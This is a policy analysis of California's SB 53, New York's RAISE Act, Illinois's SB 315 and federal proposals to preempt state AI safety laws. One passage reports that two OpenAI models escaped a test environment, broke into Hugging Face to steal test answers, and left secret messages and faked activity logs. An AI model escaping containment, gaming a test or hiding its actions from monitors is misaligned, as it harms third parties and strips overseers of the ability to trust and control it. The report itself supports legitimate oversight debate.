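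The first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against a model deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

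OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company's tests suggested that the model lacked this autonomy, although OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI also called the framework's wording ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

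The dispute shows a difficulty with making companies' own rules binding. A company can revise its rules at any time, and loose wording makes its reading of them easier to defend. To win a case, the attorney general would have to persuade a court to reject that reading.

The hardest case for the incident-reporting duty came that summer. Two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped their closed environment during an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its models' role five days later. A Cal OES official said at the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

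Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but less certain view in July. Nobody had been physically injured and the financial harm was limited, which left only the deception category. They thought the incident could fall into that category even though it happened during a test, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception. But no public evidence then showed that the models had tried to hide what they were doing, and it was doubtful that the breach demonstrated a materially increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

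Evidence of concealment emerged later in August, after the Cal OES official had spoken. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, found that the models' agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This considerably strengthens the case for deception, but the doubt about catastrophic risk remains. The investigators could study only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. SB 53 gave the state no power to order a fuller inquiry.

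Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the hack, it may have had duties under its framework, which also applies to unreleased models. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the unreleased model appeared to have reached the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI must add further safeguards before continuing development. If so, continuing without them would have violated SB 53.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law. OpenAI proposed that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. SB 53's incident requirements already cover models in internal use. The more important change would be to count a break-in like the one at Hugging Face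 as an incident without proof of injury or catastrophic risk.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack, but it is unclear whether it rests on SB 53. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, points to security commitments that OpenAI made to Bonta when it restructured in 2025 and to general state laws, such as those on consumer protection and data security. A preemption clause limited to frontier safety laws might not affect that kind of investigation. Bonta's earlier inquiry into xAI, covered in Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), concerned sexual images that its chatbot generated without the subjects' consent. As of 5 December 2026, no lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 had become public.

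California has started to build on the law. In September 2026 it enacted AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognized AI auditing system that includes independent verification organizations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that at another oversight hearing in October, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills once the legislature returned. That month Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks, a power that SB 53 does not give them. A federal ceiling that covered future state laws could stop California from adding that power.

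## How New York's RAISE Act was amended to match California, and what Illinois added

New York's legislature had already voted for the kind of court power that Anthropic recommended to California. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, barred companies from releasing dangerous models and let the state attorney general ask a judge to stop them. Governor Hochul agreed to sign it only if legislators rewrote it, and most of the rewritten law copies SB 53. Illinois then enacted much the same text and added mandatory audits.

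### The bill that passed in June 2025

The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), imposed duties on "large developers", defined by their spending on training, not by revenue. A company qualified if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. The bill also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. CSIS thinks legislators included distilled models because of DeepSeek-R1, a low-cost Chinese model released in January 2025.

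The bill's central rule barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. Deployment included a developer's own use of the model for anything except development, evaluation or legal compliance, so a developer could not avoid the rule just by keeping a model in-house.

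The bill did not define "unreasonable risk," so in a dispute a court would have had to decide whether a company's precautions were good enough. SB 53 never requires a court to make that judgment.

Large developers also had to write and publish a safety and security protocol. State officials could demand a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and they had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could also seek an injunction.

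According to CSIS, the first version of the bill also required outside evaluation and protected whistleblowers. Neither provision is in the text that passed in June, so legislators had removed them before negotiations with the governor began.

### The December agreement

The bill passed both houses on 12 June but did not reach Hochul until December. By then Newsom had signed SB 53, which gave opponents of the New York bill a milder law to point to. Hochul's opening offer copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The bill's sponsors, state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, at first refused to weaken it that much, and the talks stalled.

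Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). That is a fair criticism of the release ban, since a developer could not have known in advance which releases a court would consider banned. It applies less well to the spending thresholds, which were exact.

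Technology companies had lobbied for changes too. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the final text to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, on the understanding that the legislature would replace most of the bill's text with California's language.

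The sponsors won some concessions. They kept the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had proposed replacing with California's 15 days, and secured a new office to oversee AI developers. They also changed the wording of California's framework duty, so that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, rather than only how it "approaches" each one, as in SB 53.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework duties identical, but their wording differs, and the difference could matter in court. New York's attorney general could argue that a framework written only in general terms, like xAI's, doesn't comply because it isn't detailed. A company that publishes one framework for the whole country would then have to write it to New York's standard.

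The sponsors lost the release ban and the spending test. City & State notes that many AI companies raise large sums from investors while earning little, and that the spending test would also have covered foreign developers with lower revenue, such as those in China. A startup that spent $300 million training frontier models and had no sales would have been a large developer under the June bill. Under the agreement, it would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it would not need a framework, and the act sets no penalty if it fails to report.

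Bores said the negotiators had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the amended act the strongest law in the country. Berman and Oberfield wrote that it did not go substantively further than SB 53. The sponsors have the better case on reporting and oversight. But Berman and Oberfield are right about the safety of the models themselves, because New York, like California, now lets a company release a model regardless of its risk.

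### What the chapter amendment changed

The legislature carried out the agreement through a chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repeals and replaces the June text. Legislators introduced it on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The stricter June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it in December, so it appears to have technically been in force for about a week.

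The amendment made these changes to the main provisions:

- It dropped the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, and with it the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place against such a risk.
- It dropped the separate rule for distilled models, the duty to keep repeatable test records, and state officials' right to a nearly complete copy of the safety protocol.
- It replaced the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.
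- It replaced the safety protocol with California's frontier AI framework, in the slightly stronger wording that the sponsors had won.
- It replaced critical harm with California's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and adds loss of control.
- It kept the 72-hour deadline but replaced the definition of an incident with California's.
- It kept higher penalties for repeat violations but cut the amounts by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, and removed the reference to injunctions.
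- It moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

The amendments also copied California's requirements for transparency reports and summaries of internal-use assessments, neither of which was in the June bill. Smaller frontier developers, which had no duties under the June bill, must now report incidents.

But the new definition of an incident makes the 72-hour deadline less useful. Under the June bill, the theft of a model's weights counted as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Now, as in California, theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

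The June definition also included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and the critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI's models did something close to this when they escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. The state would still have had to show an increased risk of critical harm, but not that the models had deceived anyone.

### New York's office and its powers

The new office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in New York. It receives the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk and may share both with other governments, whereas SB 53 provides for sharing only the incident reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these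 confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

The amendment also lets DIGIT adopt regulations to implement the act, a general power that SB 53 gives no California office. DIGIT can consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers report what happened after an incident or send their frameworks to the office. It might use this power to ask for reports of stolen weights, although a developer could object that the legislature chose a narrower definition of an incident.

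The power probably does not extend to requiring controls on the models. Hochul said in September that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). But the amended act does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and the additional requirements it mentions all concern information, so requiring a kill switch would probably take a new law.

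New York's other addition is a register of large developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. A privately held company must name everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years, while a publicly traded company need only name owners of 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

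The act gives DIGIT no power to turn a company away because its models are unsafe, though the filing requirement resembles a license. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a filing, or $365,000 over a year. The attorney general may also be able to seek the larger penalties, which apply when a company fails to submit a required document.

In late 2026, state officials were preparing for the act's start date. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

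### What Illinois added

Illinois legislators finished work on SB 315, which had sponsors from both parties, at the end of May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, combines California's wording for the framework with New York's incident deadline, penalties and ownership filings, but requires the filings every year. Companies must report incidents to both the state emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, although CSIS lists the bill's deadline as 15 days.

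Illinois's framework requirement takes effect a year after its transparency report requirement, so the reports large developers publish in 2027 will summarize assessments made under a framework the state does not yet require. In practice, they can use the framework they already publish for California.

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may impose security measures such as limits on copying. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

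The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, and the state of the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

The Illinois audit would help with a problem that has already come up in California. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, outsiders could not see the evidence that would have settled the dispute. An Illinois auditor could examine such evidence. But the act asks the auditor only to check whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a company with undemanding rules could pass every year.

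Critics of the audit rule object to the lack of supervision over auditors. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois has no system for licensing or overseeing them, whereas a federal draft proposed one in June. The act also doesn't give any state office the power to write rules on auditors' qualifications or methods. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI auditing is too new to have settled standards like those in accounting.

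This gap is serious because the developer chooses and pays its auditor. A company could look for a lenient firm, and the act does not penalize auditors for careless work. State officials are entitled only to a redacted version of the report. New York is in the opposite position, because DIGIT can write rules but has no audit duty to apply them to. The auditor system that California enacted in September 2026 might supply some qualified firms, but Illinois does not require developers to use them.

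Illinois's independence rules and published reports still go beyond what the other two states have. If one company's report were much less detailed than its competitors', outsiders would notice, and the attorney general could argue that the company had not obtained a real audit.

### The three laws compared

All three laws use the same thresholds for frontier models and large developers, and nearly the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. They differ mainly in how the state finds out about a danger and how it can check what a company tells it.

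| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier AI framework | How the developer "approaches" ten matters | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | Same as California |
| Transparency report for new models | Yes | Yes | Yes, with large developers' risk summaries in machine-readable form |
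| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Office that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership filing | No | Every two years | Every year |
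| General rulemaking power | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duties that an equivalent federal rule can satisfy | Incident reports | Incident reports, with copies to the state | The whole act, if the federal rule also requires audits |

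As the last row shows, California and New York would accept a federal substitute only for incident reporting. Illinois would treat a developer that met a designated federal standard as complying with its whole act, but that standard must be substantially equivalent and include outside audits. Congress could therefore relieve companies of most of the Illinois law without preempting it, but would have to require audits.

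### What the similarity means for preemption

Hochul presented alignment with California as a goal in itself. Andrews quotes her saying that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Tech:NYC, a New York industry group, welcomed it in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the states' common framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism".

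The three laws are similar, and none forbids anything that another requires, which weakens the argument that companies face conflicting state rules. A developer could satisfy all three with one framework written in the detail New York requires, one machine-readable system card for each model, and one report per incident, sent to all three states within 72 hours, or sooner in an emergency. It would also need an annual audit for Illinois and ownership filings in two states.

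Some duplication remains. A single missed incident report could lead to three lawsuits, with combined penalties of up to $3 million for a first violation, and three attorneys general could interpret the same framework differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still describes an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. For frontier safety laws, that is more plausible as a prediction than as a description of the current laws. DIGIT may add reporting rules, California's legislators have promised more bills, and another state could require audits on different terms from those in Illinois.

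This similarity also makes the laws easier to replace. A single preemption clause can cover all three, and Congress can adopt their shared wording. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June federal draft closely tracked the state laws, and the July bill, *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), repeats some of the state definitions almost word for word.

How much each state would lose depends on which state's law Congress copied. If Congress enacted SB 53's text as a ceiling on state law, California's duties would stay much the same, but the federal government would enforce them. New York would lose its shorter deadline and DIGIT's power to write rules, and Illinois would lose its audits before the first one began. CSIS calls the removal of whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act a missed opportunity. Under a ceiling, New York could not restore them unless Congress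 left that subject to the states.

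## Preemption that puts no federal safety rules in place of state ones

If Congress turned SB 53 into a federal ceiling, developers would still have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The broadest preemption proposals would end both duties, because they bar states from regulating AI and create no equivalent federal duty. Three proposals since May 2025 have taken this approach: the moratorium in the 2025 budget bill, a House bill called the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, and the White House's March 2026 legislative framework.

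### The wording of the 2025 moratorium

The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the text of the bill's moratorium, which would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". States could still have passed AI laws, but the laws would have had no effect until the ten years were up. The same part of the bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI, but put no safety duties on developers.

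A state law could escape the moratorium if it met three conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy or adopt, for example by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits.
- It put no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design, documentation or civil liability rule. The exceptions were requirements under federal law and those that a generally applicable law imposed in the same way on comparable technology.
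- Any fee or bond it charged was reasonable, reflected actual costs and treated AI like comparable systems.

Separately, states could go on enforcing any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty.

Supporters described the ban as narrower than this. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) that the ban covered laws that specifically target AI. But the word "and" joined the three conditions for an exemption, so on a literal reading even a general consumer protection law was exempt only if its main purpose was to promote AI. A court might have avoided that result by finding that such a law doesn't regulate AI.

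Supporters often cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, objects that the act preempted only state taxes on internet access, a single well-defined subject.

### How SB 53 would have fared

Newsom signed SB 53 almost three months after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill. If the moratorium had become law, it would have made each of the act's main duties unenforceable.

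Under the moratorium, California's attorney general could not have sued a company for failing to publish a framework or for ignoring the one it had. The state might have argued that the framework duty regulates companies, not models. The moratorium's exceptions undercut that argument, because they list "documentation" among the requirements on AI models that states generally could not impose. The duty also requires a developer to follow its framework, which limits what it can do with its models.

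The transparency report is an easier case, because it documents a particular model the developer is releasing. A model sold across the country has plainly entered interstate commerce.

The moratorium's effect on incident reporting is the least clear, because the duty arises from an event rather than from the model's design or release. But a developer has to report the event only because a frontier model was involved, and the moratorium's list of barred requirements ended with the catch-all "other requirement". California's best argument would have been that a model used only inside the company has not "entered into interstate commerce". It could have made the same argument for the quarterly summaries of internal risk. Courts read interstate commerce broadly, so this argument would probably have failed. Even if it had succeeded, developers would not have had to report incidents involving released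 models.

None of the exceptions would have covered these duties. According to the legislature's findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the act is meant to create more transparency, which is different from speeding up AI adoption. No federal law imposed the same requirements. A court would probably not treat SB 53 as generally applicable either, according to *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock, 2025), because the act places new requirements specifically on AI companies.

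The House added the remaining exception, for criminal penalties, shortly before its vote. SB 53 carries only civil penalties, so the exception would not have applied. California could have saved the framework duty by making it a crime to break it, which would have been an odd result for a measure meant to lighten regulation. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025), an analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that the Senate's first version dropped the exception and concludes that both chambers' versions would curb laws like the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature was then considering.

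### From ten years to five

Senate rules keep provisions that are mainly about non-budget policy out of budget bills. To satisfy these rules, Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and renamed it a "temporary pause", according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*.

Accounts differed on whether a state could have kept its AI laws by turning down the money. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* described the pause as applying to states that wanted a share of a $500 million fund. The Center for American Progress read it as a direct ban because the operative sentence forbade enforcement without mentioning funding. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought private companies could probably have enforced that sentence in court. If so, a developer facing a lawsuit over its safety framework could have asked a judge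 to block the case, regardless of the Commerce Department's view.

On 29 June, Senators Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year version. It exempted generally applicable laws on subjects such as deceptive business practices, children's online safety and the use of a person's voice or image, provided they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) argued that this condition would probably defeat the exemption's purpose. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops people from copying musicians' voices without permission, but nearly all of that law's burden falls on AI companies.

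Frontier safety laws had even less chance of qualifying. The list of exempt subjects did not include catastrophic risk, and the whole burden of a law like SB 53 falls on AI developers. For these laws, the compromise would only have moved the end of the ban from 2035 to 2030. The deal collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

### The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act

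Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, revived the idea that September with H.R. 5388, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The bill would bar states for five years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, and copies the House moratorium's exceptions almost word for word. It would therefore make SB 53's requirements for a framework, transparency reports and incident reports unenforceable for the same reasons the moratorium would have.

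In *Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025), the congressman's office described the bill as a moratorium on "new" state mandates, but the bill's text covers "any law or regulation", old or new.

The bill does exempt requirements that a state sets for AI it buys or uses itself, as long as they don't amount to "de facto regulations of private parties". California could use this exception to demand a safety framework from a company that wanted to sell it a chatbot. If the state insisted that the framework cover every model the company made, the company could object that California was regulating it through a contract. California could not use the exception to require a framework from a developer with no state contracts.

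The White House would have 30 days to draw up a national AI action plan. The plan would have to outline steps on incident reporting and set goals for testing AI systems, but the bill gives no agency new authority to impose requirements on developers, such as making them report dangerous incidents. The plan would also advise Congress on whether to extend the moratorium.

The bill would block state laws for the full five years, which it presents as time to develop "national guardrails", even if Congress never wrote any.

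House leaders referred the bill to a subcommittee on 19 December 2025, according to Plural Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which lists no votes on it. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

### The White House framework of 20 March 2026

The moratorium's defeat left broad agreement that Congress should not preempt state AI laws without a national framework, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026). There was no such agreement on what the framework should contain. The White House's four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress for federal rules on subjects such as children's use of AI and digital copies of people's voices, but it proposes no safety duties for frontier developers.

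It says that "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development", because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security.

The White House asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies "possess sufficient technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities" and "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns", partly by consulting developers. This would give the government more expertise, but it would not require developers to publish a safety plan or report an incident. The White House also opposes creating any new federal body to write AI rules.

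The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the framework a major step forward but pointed out that it has no transparency or testing requirements for frontier companies and no whistleblower protections. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, saw the framework mostly as a way to get rid of California's and New York's laws without replacing them.

The framework would leave these powers to the states:

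- enforcing laws of general applicability against AI developers and users, including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud
- deciding through zoning where companies can build data centers and other AI infrastructure
- setting rules for the state's own use of AI, for example in policing and public schools

SB 53 and the RAISE Act fit none of these categories. Whether they would be preempted is still unclear, because the White House never defines "AI development". *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), by lawyers at Nelson Mullins in the National Law Review, calls the boundary between development rules and general laws "undefined and untested".

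The duties in the state laws fall on both sides of any likely boundary between developing a model and selling or using it. A frontier AI framework covers how a company tests its models and protects unreleased weights, which looks like development. A developer must provide a transparency report only when it releases a model, so a state could argue that this duty regulates the sale of a finished product. Critical safety incidents can happen before or after release. New York's ownership filing is harder to classify because it applies to large companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Congress might in effect strike the word "develop" from that rule and leave the rest.

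The framework also says Congress should preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". This test is equally loose, because the White House offers no way to measure a burden. California could argue that SB 53 imposes no undue burden, since it mostly requires large companies to publish the kind of documents that several of them already published voluntarily.

The White House would also stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. That restriction probably wouldn't affect SB 53, because that law penalizes a company for its own conduct, such as failing to report an incident.

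The framework's stated reasons for preemption are a better guide to which state laws it would affect than its definitions are. Its foreign policy and national security concerns apply more strongly to frontier models than to hiring software or chatbots for children, so a bill that followed it would probably target frontier safety laws. But the March framework predates what Bullock calls a "remarkable shift" among officials after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so it may no longer describe what the White House would accept.

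### Whether no rule is better than several

Supporters of these proposals argue that a gap in regulation does less harm than conflicting state rules. The findings in Baumgartner's bill state that divergent rules force companies to deal with several agencies, can deter investment, and hurt small businesses most. The findings also state that standards for governing AI are still maturing, which implies that states may lock in bad rules too early. In *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, the R Street Institute calls the state laws confusing, contradictory and costly. Even Haykel, who opposed the moratorium, accepts that uniform rules would in principle spare smaller companies high compliance costs.

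This is a weak argument against frontier safety laws, because their heavier duties don't apply to small companies and the three laws are already very similar. Baumgartner also warned against making innovators ask the government for permission, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

The other main argument is that existing law already deals with the real harms. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the law already covers many of the abuses people fear from AI, including fraud and discrimination. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* lists general laws it expected to survive the five-year version, such as civil rights law, product recall powers and the right to sue for damages under common law.

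This is a reasonable answer for fraud and discrimination. A bank that turns down applicants because they are Black breaks the law whether or not it used AI to make the decision, and its victims can sue.

Catastrophic risk is different because these laws mostly operate after someone has been hurt or deceived. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the company keeps the results to itself. Nobody can sue for damages because nobody has been injured. A deceptive-practices case would also be difficult if the company has said nothing misleading about the model. Securities law can require publicly traded companies to disclose serious business risks, but it is meant to inform investors and may not cover a private company's test results. So general law creates no dependable duty to disclose a catastrophic risk before harm occurs. A lawsuit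 afterwards could compensate some victims, but the damages could easily exceed what the company can pay.

SB 53 fills part of this gap. A large developer would have to summarize its risk assessments when it released the model, although it could redact details that would endanger public safety. California's legislature made these reports mandatory because it found voluntary disclosure inconsistent and insufficient across the industry. The incident-reporting duty adds less, since most of its categories also apply only after someone has been harmed.

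If, as the White House argues, frontier development is too important to national security for states to regulate, that is a reason for Congress to regulate it. The Foundation for American Innovation drew a similar conclusion and urged Congress to set national transparency and disclosure duties for frontier developers "sooner rather than later".

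## Preemption of laws on model development: the Great American AI Act draft

The White House's March 2026 framework did not define "AI development." The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defined it that June. The 269-page text was a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. It would bar state laws on model development for three years and, unlike the White House framework, impose safety duties on frontier developers.

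The draft would have the federal government regulate how companies build AI models and leave states to regulate how people and companies use them. Frontier safety laws cover both.

### The clause and its definitions

Under the preemption clause in Section 121, no state or local government could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

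The clause covers models of any size, although the draft's main federal safety duties apply only to frontier models. If a hospital trained a small model to read X-rays, states could not regulate that training specifically, and the draft's frontier rules would not apply to it either.

Development means anything a developer does with a model, or directs others to do, before deploying it. The draft gives three examples:

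- choosing the objectives for training or fine-tuning
- training or fine-tuning the model, or otherwise substantially changing its weights
- evaluating the model and deciding whether it meets the safety or capability thresholds for deployment.

A company that fine-tunes an existing model counts as the developer of the new version. Development can therefore restart after release whenever a company retrains a model for an update.

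The exceptions protect laws of general applicability and remedies under common law, the judge-made law behind claims such as negligence. They also protect laws on activities that occur "upon or after" deployment, including distributing a model or offering a product built on it. A final exception preserves the powers the draft gives states, mainly to help enforce the federal rules.

### Two ways to read "specifically regulating"

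Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts have no direct precedent for it. They could apply either a facial or a functional test.

Under a facial test, a court looks at what a state law says it regulates. Bullock's example is the CAN-SPAM Act, a 2003 federal law on marketing email, which preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate the use of email for commercial messages. If courts read the AI draft this way, a state law about offering chatbots to children would not be preempted, even if companies had to retrain their models to comply.

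Under a functional test, a court looks at what a law makes companies do. The Supreme Court took this approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had forbidden slaughterhouses to butcher animals that could not walk or to sell their meat, and it required workers to euthanize such animals immediately. Federal rules allowed slaughterhouses to process pigs in that condition if inspectors found them fit. (Bullock describes the pigs as inhumanely raised, but the California law turned on whether an animal could walk.)

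The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from adding to federal requirements on how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that its sales ban dealt with what slaughterhouses sold, not how they operated. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". It reasoned that a state could otherwise impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced without following that rule.

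A state could try the same thing with AI by barring companies from offering a model to the public until they had tested whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. On its face, this law would regulate the offering of a product, which the draft lets states do. But a company could comply only by testing the model before deployment, and the draft counts such testing as development. The law would probably pass a facial test but fail a functional one. The same is probably true of the ban in New York's original RAISE Act on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk.

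Bullock expects courts to prefer a functional test. They have already applied one to preemption clauses in federal laws on clean air, energy efficiency and trucking, to stop states from evading those clauses through clever drafting. On his reading, the draft would preempt any law that mainly serves to regulate development, or that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop models.

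He concedes that the clauses in those cases were broader than "specifically regulating". The draft's statement of purpose also points toward a narrower reading, since it refers to state regulation "specifically targeting" development, and a law can affect development without targeting it. The draft also expressly protects laws on distributing and offering AI products, while the meat act had no equally broad exception for sales.

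A purely functional test would leave little of the exception for deployment, because almost any rule about how a model behaves can affect how a company trains it, while a purely facial test would let states rewrite every development rule as a condition of release. A court would therefore probably look for a middle position, perhaps by striking down conditions of release that specify development work and upholding rules that a company can meet without changing the model's weights.

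### What would happen to SB 53

No court has interpreted the clause, so this analysis is an inference from the wording of the draft and of SB 53.

The duty to publish and follow a frontier AI framework is the part of California's SB 53 most likely to be preempted. The thresholds, tests and pre-release reviews that a framework must describe closely resemble the draft's example of evaluating a model against safety thresholds. California could argue that it regulates only publishing, but SB 53 also requires companies to follow what they publish. A court might uphold the parts of the framework that concern released models, such as incident response, but California would then be enforcing a plan for handling accidents without the testing meant to prevent them.

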